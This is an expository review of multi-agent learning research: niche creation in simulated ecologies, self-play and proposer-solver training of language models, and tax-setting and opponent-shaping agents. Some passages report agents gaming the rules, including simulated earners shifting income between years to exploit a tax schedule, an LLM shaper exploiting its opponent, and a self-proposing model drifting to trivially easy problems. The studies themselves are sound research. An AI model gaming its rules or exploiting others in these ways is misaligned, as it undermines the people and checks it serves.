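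Geb, another simulated ecology, offers the clearest evidence of what happens as a world grows. It passes the activity test of Bedau and colleagues, including a stricter version. Channon, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, measured an individual's complexity by the number of different genes that helped build its neural network. The experiment varied the length of the square world, $L$, and the maximum number of neurons per individual, $M$, with 20 runs for each combination. In simplified form, a formula that fitted the results closely is

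$$\text{maximum complexity} \approx a + b \log \frac{LM}{L + M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $L$ and $M$ are both 20, the fraction is 10. Raising only the neuron limit to 80 brings the fraction to 16, and no neuron limit, however high, can bring it to 20. Raising both to 80 brings it to 40. Larger brains are therefore of limited use in a small world, and a larger world is of limited use to small brains.

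Even when both grow, complexity rises only logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount. Channon concludes that complexity comparable to nature's would almost certainly need growth that is faster than logarithmic. It is also hard to tell what Geb's agents are doing, so the extra genes are not evidence of a long series of new behaviours.

Later ecologies had richer worlds but still small populations. Neural MMO held at most 128 agents at a time, and they inherited nothing from parents. In JaxLife (2024), up to 256 agents evolved to gather resources and could program robots as tools. Agents were born and died in the 2023 simulation where foragers became greedier as competitors multiplied, but that world was much smaller than the one Bejjani and colleagues built.

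### A world with no reward

Bejjani and colleagues removed rewards. Their agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. An agent that gathers enough resources can produce a child, which inherits its neural network with small random mutations. Policies change only through these mutations, so an agent never learns during its lifetime. It also has no memory, so it acts only on what it currently senses.

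Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy. The water flows back downhill and the energy is lost, but new energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass. Agents are made of biomass. Each needs a fixed amount to exist and must collect more before it can reproduce. The total biomass in the world never changes, and biomass doesn't move by itself. When an agent dies, from thirst, old age or an attack, everything it was carrying falls onto its square.

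Agents in this world can therefore move the resource they depend on without destroying it, unlike the agents that stripped the orchard. Later generations can still find what earlier ones lost. The population can also grow and shrink, whereas Malthusian reinforcement learning kept the total population fixed.

### How the dead created a niche

One series of experiments was set on a beach, with water on one side and land on the other. In a typical run on a grid of 256 by 256 squares, the agents could sense only their own condition and the resources on their own square. By step 5,000, every agent that had started on land had died for lack of water. Those in the water were multiplying quickly because the water was full of uneaten biomass.

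Some of their descendants wandered ashore, could not find their way back, and died. Each death moved a little biomass from the water to the land, while the total stayed the same. By step 50,000, the amount on land had nearly doubled, and the population was shrinking because too little biomass remained in the water. By step 125,000, almost all of it was on land. The last agent died at around step 185,000.

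In another run, the agents also had a compass that showed which way they were facing. The run began the same way, with biomass piling up on land and the population falling, but some agents used the compass to drift into the corners, where they were relatively safe. Around step 150,000, agents began travelling inland to eat and returning to the water, a behaviour Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population remained largely stable until the run ended at step 2,000,000.

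The compass let an agent follow a simple policy, such as walking toward the water whenever it ran low and walking inland when it was full. Without a compass or a memory, an agent surrounded by dry land cannot tell where the water is.

The agents' own failures had made this policy more valuable. At the start, the water held plenty of food, and agents had little reason to leave. As biomass moved inland, agents that stayed in the water fared worse, while a lineage that could make the round trip gained access to a large store of food. This was a challenge in Leibo and colleagues' sense. It also meets Maley's requirement that organisms create niches themselves, though the designers' rules for biomass and water made this niche possible.

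### What a larger world changed

Bejjani and colleagues repeated the beach experiment in worlds of five sizes, with four runs for each combination of world size and agent type. They increased the starting population in proportion to the area and counted a run as mining if the biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below its peak.

| Squares per side | Starting agents | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
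|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs are a small sample, so the researchers also compared 192 runs at two of these sizes. At any given time, populations in the 512-square world were about 25 times less likely to die out than those in the 128-square world, and about six times more likely to start mining. The compass had an even larger effect on mining, raising the rate about 35-fold (margin of error 14 to 89).

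Mining occurred more reliably in large worlds but removed a smaller share of the biomass on land. The first mining event removed an average of about 14 per cent in the largest world, compared with 82 per cent in the two smallest-world runs where mining occurred. This may be because much of the land in a large world is too far from water for a return trip.

The shape of the land also affected whether agents mined. In 512-square worlds, agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three beside a channel and two around a lake. On the island and the isthmus, an agent can always reach water by walking straight east or west, but the other terrains have no such simple rule. This suggests that the agents had evolved a fixed sense of direction rather than a general ability to find their way.

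Starting with more agents in the same space made no difference. In the 256-square world, populations that began with 128 agents mined as often as those that began with 8,192. The available resources determined population size, so all of them soon reached a similar size. Adding biomass did help, because it supported a larger population throughout the run. A designer who wants the benefits of a large population therefore has to provide enough resources to sustain it.

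### Is it more than an average?

A large world might look more stable only because it contains many small parts whose separate ups and downs tend to cancel out. To test this, Bejjani and colleagues compared four runs of the 512-square world with 16 runs of the 256-square world and 64 runs of the 128-square world, so that each set had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents.

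Agents with a compass mined in every run of the largest world and in 15 of the 16 runs in middle-sized worlds, but mining was unreliable in the smallest worlds, where many populations died out. If size had only smoothed out the fluctuations, mining should have been about equally common in all three sets. The researchers conclude that size changes the ecology itself.

The test rules out simple averaging, but a large world has another advantage that requires no new kind of ecology. Suppose a small world has a 50% chance of producing a lineage that can mine. Of 16 separate worlds like this, about half will fail. If they are joined, one successful lineage can spread to the rest, and the chance that none appears is $0.5^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000. Bejjani and colleagues give a similar explanation. A larger population produces more mutations, and a locally successful type takes longer to spread,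 so more alternatives survive in the meantime.

A large world also made the outcome depend less on the choice of neural network. In the 256-square world, all populations with the smallest network died out, as did half of those with the largest. In the 512-square world, populations with either network mined consistently, and those with the largest survived to the end.

### Sight and killing

In a separate experiment set in open water, agents could kill others in the squares in front of them. Some could also see the seven-by-seven area of squares around them. In the largest world, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for blind ones. In the 128-square world, the averages were much closer, at roughly 1,100 and 850. Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating, which suggests that they had evolved to head for visible food.

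They also attacked more selectively. In the largest world, about 1.5 per cent of their actions were attacks, and they killed 0.73 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked about four times as often and killed 0.24 agents per attack.

The kill rate is an imperfect measure of skill, however, because one attack can hit several agents at once. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters where almost any attack would kill, and in some of the smaller worlds they killed more per attack than sighted agents did. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the cause of the high kill rates hard to identify. The larger and steadier populations are better evidence that sight was useful.

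### Why this is not yet growing complexity

The beach experiment shows that agents can create a niche by affecting a shared resource, and that some lineage is more likely to fill that niche in a larger world. It does not show that complexity keeps rising. Bejjani and colleagues counted mining events, extinctions and kills, but did not apply the activity statistics or test for novelty and learnability.

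Mining also came near the end of the sequence. In one of the largest worlds, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach after the first clearing, and groups of agents there evolved mining a second time. On an island, agents cleared the shore, left new biomass behind as trips became harder, and then cleared that too. Agents responded to each new buildup by mining again, and no later skill built on mining the way ramp defence and box surfing built on earlier skills.

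The agents' simplicity may be part of the reason. An agent with no memory can't remember where it found food or plan a route, which limits how much it could gain from a richer niche. Geb's results support this, because its larger worlds soon stopped adding complexity unless the neural networks could grow too. Nobody has tested whether agents with memory would develop more complex behavior on the beach.

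The experiment is also indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Mining evolved through mutation and selection over many generations, and most agents that went inland without the skill died there. A reinforcement learner could adjust its policy after a failed episode and try again, but it would need a reward to learn from, and it might settle on staying in the water before the round trip became worthwhile.

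### Larger populations of language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers can now run whole populations of language-model agents. Unlike the agents in classic simulations, these start with background knowledge of the world, so a behaviour that is new to the simulation may already be covered by that knowledge.

This makes novelty harder to judge. *TerraLingua* gives its agents no set objective, and an "AI anthropologist" interprets their behaviour afterwards. This avoids listing every interesting behaviour in advance, but the result depends on what the AI observer flags as notable. *Jevolution* (2026), a simulated ecology in which offspring inherit mutated traits, warns against reading too much into population curves. Its population numbers may look like predator-prey cycles, but immigration and built-in capacity limits also shape them.

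Adding agents without enlarging a shared resource can ruin it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) increased the number of agents in GovSim, the shared-resource test described earlier, from 5 to 100 while keeping the pool's capacity at 100 units. Each agent's sustainable share of a full pool therefore falls from 10 units a month to half a unit, and a single agent that takes everything ruins the pool. All the comparison methods did worse as agents joined and had almost completely collapsed by 50 agents. The paper's own method, which divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents present, produced almost no overuse at any population size. On the beach, by contrast, the resources grew in proportion to the starting population.

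*Avalon-M1* describes how OpenAI resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with groups of agents that could message one another. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. But the researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, so the agents did not generate the sequence of challenges themselves. It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody tried the problem with a single agent.

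In *Avalon-M1*'s analysis of agent organisations, larger groups wrote more code in total but less per agent, and public communication grew faster than group size. The paper also cites evidence that coordination helps less as individual agents get stronger.

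## Do skills learned against other agents carry over to other tasks?

Skills learned against other agents carry over unevenly to some other tasks, and researchers disagree about why. In 2019, agents trained to play hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of five related tests. Since 2025, small language models that play simple games against themselves have improved at maths and science questions they never practised. Some of that improvement probably comes from abilities the models already had.

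Leibo and colleagues proposed autocurricula as a solution to the "problem problem", the shortage of good training environments. An arms race does little to relieve that shortage if it makes agents better only at the game they are playing, because someone still has to build a new game for each new skill. For example, the programs in *Digital Red Queen* got better at beating unfamiliar opponents, but only at Core War.

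Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another. Researchers can test for it by giving the agent the new task with no further training, or by fine-tuning the agent, which means continuing its training on the new task. If the earlier training was useful, the fine-tuned agent should learn faster or reach a higher final performance than an agent trained from scratch.

### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

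*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* tested hide-and-seek agents in the same simulated world as the game, with the same kinds of objects and the same actions. The researchers compared them with agents that started from random networks and agents that had trained on a curiosity bonus. On four of the tests, the researchers fine-tuned the agents. For object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from its memory.

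| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both groups |
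| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", or too mixed together for fine-tuning to separate. A hider may have learned to build a fort around itself during a head start without learning a general way to enclose things. They think the agents reused ways of representing objects and rooms, rather than whole skills, in the three successful tests.

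They also tested copies of the agents from each of the six stages of the arms race. On lock and return, which tests memory, agents from each stage did better than those from the stage before, and agents from the last stage scored 20 per cent higher than agents from the first. On object counting, agents from the first stage did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability.

On the two building tests, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. The advantage on the blueprint test therefore probably did not come from learning to build forts or use ramps, the skills the experiment is best known for.

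In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on a much wider range of games. Its XLand system generated three-dimensional worlds and games with many goals, some competitive and some cooperative. Without fine-tuning, the trained agents could take part in games they had not seen in training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But XLand varied the maps and goals as well as the other players, so the result doesn't show how much the other players contributed to this ability.

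### Language models that play themselves

A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so a game may teach it something new or just give it practice in using what it knows. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games in which one player's gain is the other's loss: noughts and crosses, a negotiation over wood and gold, and Kuhn poker, which is played with a three-card deck. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. One network plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. It receives a reward only at the end of a game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

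The two sides may not have equal chances. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the first player has an advantage, and a model could receive credit for moving first rather than for playing well. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, $b_{G,p}$, for each player $p$ in each game $G$. After a game with result $R$, the update is

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b_{G,p}$$

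The advantage, $A$, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model wrote. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second an advantage of 1.4, ignoring the small change a single game makes to the average.

Without these role-conditioned advantages, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates that pushed the models toward a degenerate policy.

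With them, scores rose on a set of eight benchmarks covering maths, graduate-level science and general knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Base" models have learned mainly to predict text, while "Instruct" models have had further training to follow requests.

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
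| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first four models, on which the paper bases its main claim, gained 2.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The fifth, which had already had extensive training in reasoning, gained 1.4.

The 25,000 games were wins by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. Self-play gave every model a higher average score than imitation did, although Llama did better with imitation on two of the maths benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, imitation alone gave 5.7 of the 10.5 points, so examples of good play could produce about half of the gain without any competition during the model's own training.

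Liu and colleagues think the games teach general habits of reasoning. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 game records and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the game records and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less, appearing in 78 per cent of the game records and 28 per cent of the maths solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they could be much the same if training had simply made the model reason more carefully about everything.

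### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A reward for winning reinforces whatever the model wrote during a game it won. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that such a reward therefore can't distinguish a fact about one game, such as that a king beats a queen, from a method that works elsewhere, such as listing the cases and comparing their expected values. They also point out that a game's rules stay fixed, whereas each step in a maths problem can create a new problem to solve.

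Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the reasoning. The two scores then change the advantage:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

The first score, $\varphi$, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for reasoning that could apply anywhere. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. If a win has an advantage of 0.6, the advantage rises to 0.8 when both scores are at their highest and falls to −0.2 when both are at their lowest. With a negative advantage, training makes the model less likely to play that way again, even though it won.

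Feng and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over the same eight benchmarks from 33.1 to 43.3. This is slightly below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for ordinary self-play in *SPIRAL*. When Feng and colleagues ran *SPIRAL* themselves, it reached only 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of the 10.5 originally reported. The rerun may have had too little training, since their experiments took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with about 200 hours on faster processors in the original.

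Some of the gains also rest on very few questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems, rose from 10 to 20 per cent, a gain of three problems. With the second score, $\psi$, removed, the gain fell to one problem.

GPT-4's scores for reasoning quality are now part of the reward, so any improvement over *SPIRAL* doesn't come from competition alone. Two other language models gave largely similar scores, and human judges also rated the new model's reasoning as more abstract. These results make it less likely that the method rewards a quirk of GPT-4, but the designers still had to decide in advance what kind of reasoning should transfer.

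### Setting problems instead of playing games

Models can also challenge each other through proposer-and-solver training, in which one model writes problems and another tries to solve them, or a single model does both. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model. For one kind of problem, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict that output. In other problems, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program itself. Because the model writes the problems and the computer checks the answers, no person has to do either.

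If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver gets a problem right in four of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this scheme as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, so the proposer gains nothing from an impossible task, as in unsupervised environment design.

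Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained this way on code alone improved their average maths scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on coding problems from experts gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

However, a model that sets its own problems may start to make them easy. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a version of *Absolute Zero* that soon solved nearly everything it set itself. By step 100, some of its programs did no more than multiply a number by three. The researchers attribute this to using one network both to write the problems and to determine how hard they are.

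They replaced it with four teachers and four students, each a small set of extra weights attached to the same base model. A teacher's reward is the failure rate of the student it faces, or zero if the student never succeeds. The program uses a method from the AlphaStar league that tends to pair teachers and students of similar strength. Every ten steps, it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest members.

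The students' success rates now rose and fell as each side caught up with the other, and the teachers' programs grew more complex throughout the 200 steps of training. The population averaged 27.0 per cent on a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 17.3 per cent for the single model. The population's average maths score was 38.2, compared with 34.1 for the single model.

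One teacher and one student were enough to stop the drift toward easy problems, and they beat the single model on most benchmarks. Separating the two roles therefore seems to matter more than having a population. The comparison somewhat favours the population, though, because each of its eight members had as much training as the single model, and the students benefited from what their teachers had learned.

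Whether this is an autocurriculum depends on the definition. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent that sets tasks as part of the environment, because it does not compete or cooperate with the solver within the same task. *PopuLoRA* largely fits Leibo and colleagues' broader definition, because its teachers and students are both adaptive units and what one side learns changes which policies work best for the other. *Absolute Zero* fits less well because its proposer and solver are the same network, although the hide-and-seek agents also shared a network.

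A clearer difference is that seekers earn reward for seeing hiders, while teachers earn it for setting problems of the right difficulty. In that respect, *PopuLoRA* is closer to the newer meaning of "autocurriculum".

### New abilities, or old ones brought out?

Some language models improve even when their rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. So a higher score after self-play does not prove that the model learned anything from the games.

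One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the remainder 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

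A second explanation is that clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a policy, may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as solving maths problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect to changes in how varied the model's answers are rather than to anything it learns from the rewards. There is also evidence that clipping has too little effect to explain the gains, and that stronger models from other families can benefit. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, partly because the experiments used different models, prompts and settings.

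*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the idea of dormant ability more directly by training models on strings of random text, with rewards decided by a coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither the string nor the reward contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have made the difference. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and that random updates sometimes reinforce it.

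In one control in *SPIRAL*, the model played against an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed instead of improving the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that uninformative rewards are not enough to improve reasoning. But beating a random player still depends partly on the quality of the moves, so the rewards were not truly random. A more direct test would keep self-play and decide each game's winner by a coin toss.

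They also trained models against two fixed opponents, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. These models improved at first, but less than with self-play, and then levelled off. The win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent over training, while a self-play model won 51 to 52 per cent of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. This supports the claim that an evenly matched opponent helps. The model trained against Gemini may have improved less partly because it never won at the start, and so had no wins to learn from.

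The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, so results on that contest provide some evidence too. After self-play on all three games, Qwen3-4B's score there rose from 6.2 to 13.3 per cent. This makes it less likely that memory alone explains the improvement, although Qwen3 came out a few months after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems. Octothinker's gain of 8.0 points also shows that the benefit isn't confined to Qwen.

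Other results from the same experiments suggest that the models already had much of the ability before they played the games. The three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already been trained further in following instructions or reasoning gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B's average to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. Kuhn poker has only three cards and little strategy to learn, so it is unlikely to have taught the model most of what it needed for contest maths.

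The base model was also surprisingly bad at the games. It won 17.5 per cent of its noughts-and-crosses games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while random moves won 24.5 per cent. It was probably failing at something basic, such as giving a legal move in the required form. After self-play on all three games, its average win rate across six games was 59.5 per cent. An instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6 per cent, so self-play brought the base model to about the level that ordinary training can reach.

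The proposer-and-solver results are harder to explain as an effect of random rewards, because a computer checks every answer. In *PopuLoRA*, the single model and the population started from the same base model, so both began with the same memorized material and latent abilities. The population's higher scores therefore suggest that harder problems helped, but they don't show whether the students learned new methods or became more reliable at using old ones.

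Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe this as its own research question, with recent work examining when training can bring out hidden ability and when it fails. The answer affects how much self-play could ease the shortage of training tasks. Bringing out existing abilities is useful, but the gains should stop once the model can use what it already knows. Liu and colleagues found that gains began to level off with longer training. That could mean the models had no hidden ability left to bring out, or only that the three simple games had no new strategies left to learn, as Leibo and colleagues would expect.

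## Can the outcome be predicted or steered?

Researchers can often predict what a group of learning agents will do to a shared resource, but rarely how the agents will do it. Designers choose the rules and rewards, but the behaviour comes from the agents' responses to one another. A planner can steer those responses by taxing the agents, an individual agent can steer them by influencing how its opponents learn, and designers can change the resource itself. These methods have worked in simulations, but some also gave agents new ways to exploit the rules or each other.

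### What could researchers have foreseen?

Gordon and Hardin had explained decades earlier why people who share a resource but act separately would overharvest it, so the collapse in the commons game was no surprise. But neither theory implied that Perolat and colleagues' agents would recover by knocking one another out of the game. Similarly, a designer might have guessed that hiders would shelter behind boxes, but not that seekers would ride on them.

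Such changes are hard to predict from an individual's rewards. In the commons game, the harvest was still close to its peak when agents began picking their apples earlier in the episode. A designer who tracked the timing of the harvest could have anticipated the drop in the total.

Some systems may be hard to predict even with good measures. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) review the problems that can arise when learners adapt to one another. A single agent using Q-learning reliably finds the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents using it can cycle forever. In some models, a small change in how much the agents explore abruptly changes which outcomes are stable. Other models are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, and chaos can become the norm as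 the number of agents grows. Most of this evidence comes from small, abstract games. Hammond, Chan and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time.

### A planner that learns to set taxes

A separate learner, or planner, can be rewarded for how well the whole group does. In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues did this in a simulated economy where agents gather stone and wood, trade, and build houses for coins. Agents that earned little from building learned to gather and sell materials, while the best builders learned to buy them. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket, and all agents received an equal share of the revenue.

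The agents learned to maximise their own utility, which for agent $i$ was

$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the agent's coins after tax and $L_i$ is the work it has done. The positive constant $\eta$ makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. The planner learned to maximise social welfare, defined either as equality multiplied by productivity or as an average of the agents' utilities weighted towards those with low incomes.

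Training the planner and the agents together is unstable, because a new tax changes how the agents should behave and their new behaviour changes which tax works best. Zheng and colleagues needed a hand-designed curriculum to keep training stable. They phased in the penalty for working and then the taxes, so that unskilled agents would not give up before they had learned to earn anything. They also started with highly random tax rates, so the agents had learned to respond to many tax schedules by the time the planner began to optimise.

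In a simpler economy where each agent makes a single decision, the planner found almost the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the full economy, the planner did better than the formula. The table shows the improvement on one of the maps.

| Measure of welfare | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted average utility | 8% | 2% |

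The formula fell short partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes led the best builder to buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and the poorest gatherers earned less even though their own tax rates had not changed.

The agents also learned to game the taxes. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns all 200 in one year, it pays only 60. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income between years under the planner's schedule, because it taxed some high incomes at lower rates than middling ones. They did not do this under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. Welfare was still higher under the planner's schedule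 than under the other taxes.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner's advantage depends on the researchers' choice of welfare measure and on the simulation including every way people could respond. The simulated agents could not hide income or move abroad, for example. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use in real policy, and they could not give an intuitive explanation of the schedules the planner learned. They also say the method maintains its performance with more agents, but the gains they reported were smaller with ten agents than with four. Stone and wood kept reappearing after agents gathered them, so the planner never had to prevent a collapse like the one in the orchard.

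### Shaping how others learn

A tax planner needs authority over everyone, but an ordinary player can also steer others by taking into account how they learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach, called opponent shaping, with a method named LOLA.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that define two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ while treating $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its return after the opponent's next learning step. If each policy has only one adjustable number, the update is

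$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's step size and $\eta$ is the opponent's. The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ is how much the agent gains when the opponent's policy changes, and the last factor is how much the agent can alter the direction in which the opponent learns.

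Suppose a higher $\theta_1$ makes the agent more willing to return favours, and a higher $\theta_2$ makes the opponent more cooperative. Returning favours reduces the agent's reward by 0.3 for now, so the first term is −0.3 and an ordinary learner becomes less willing to return them. But the opponent's cooperation increases the agent's reward by 2, and returning favours increases the opponent's incentive to cooperate by 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the second term is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total is 0.7, so a LOLA agent becomes more willing to return favours.

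Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, in 81 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered this strategy.

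Foerster and colleagues also asked whether shaping would start an arms race, with agents learning to shape other shapers. They tested a more advanced agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA agents earned against each other in the same comparison. A LOLA agent therefore had no reason to switch to the more advanced method, although the test covered only one further step in one simple game.

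The original LOLA method assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. A LOLA agent also needs to know the opponent's policy. In a game where agents cooperate by collecting coins of their own colour, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but the share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policies from past moves.

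Newer methods learn by trial and error how to shape an opponent. *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains that the opponent updates its policy after every episode, while the shaper updates only after a series of episodes. The shaper's total reward over the series therefore reflects how its behaviour changed the opponent.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this approach to train copies of a small language model. The table shows the average reward per round in two games. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer.

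| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Shaping helped both players when their interests coincided and let the shaper exploit its opponent when they did not. In another test, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86. Whether shaping benefits the opponent therefore depends on the shaper's payoffs. These models could only choose between two moves, so the experiment does not show how agents that can talk would behave.

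In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to discover a learning rule instead of designing one themselves. The resulting agent sees only its own payoffs and the moves in its own games. After 50 matches of a Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner was cooperating with it 92.9 per cent of the time, while the agent cooperated only 16.4 per cent of the time. Yet two copies of the agent ended up cooperating with each other in 99.8 per cent of rounds. When the agent played its final strategy from the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated only 14.1 per cent of the time. The agent had therefore succeeded by changing its behaviour as its opponent learned. In the more complex coin game, however, the discovered rule was almost the same as ordinary learning.

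### From extortion to restraint

Agents can also learn to cooperate without any special shaping method. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that remember every round of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate, but when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents learned to defect.

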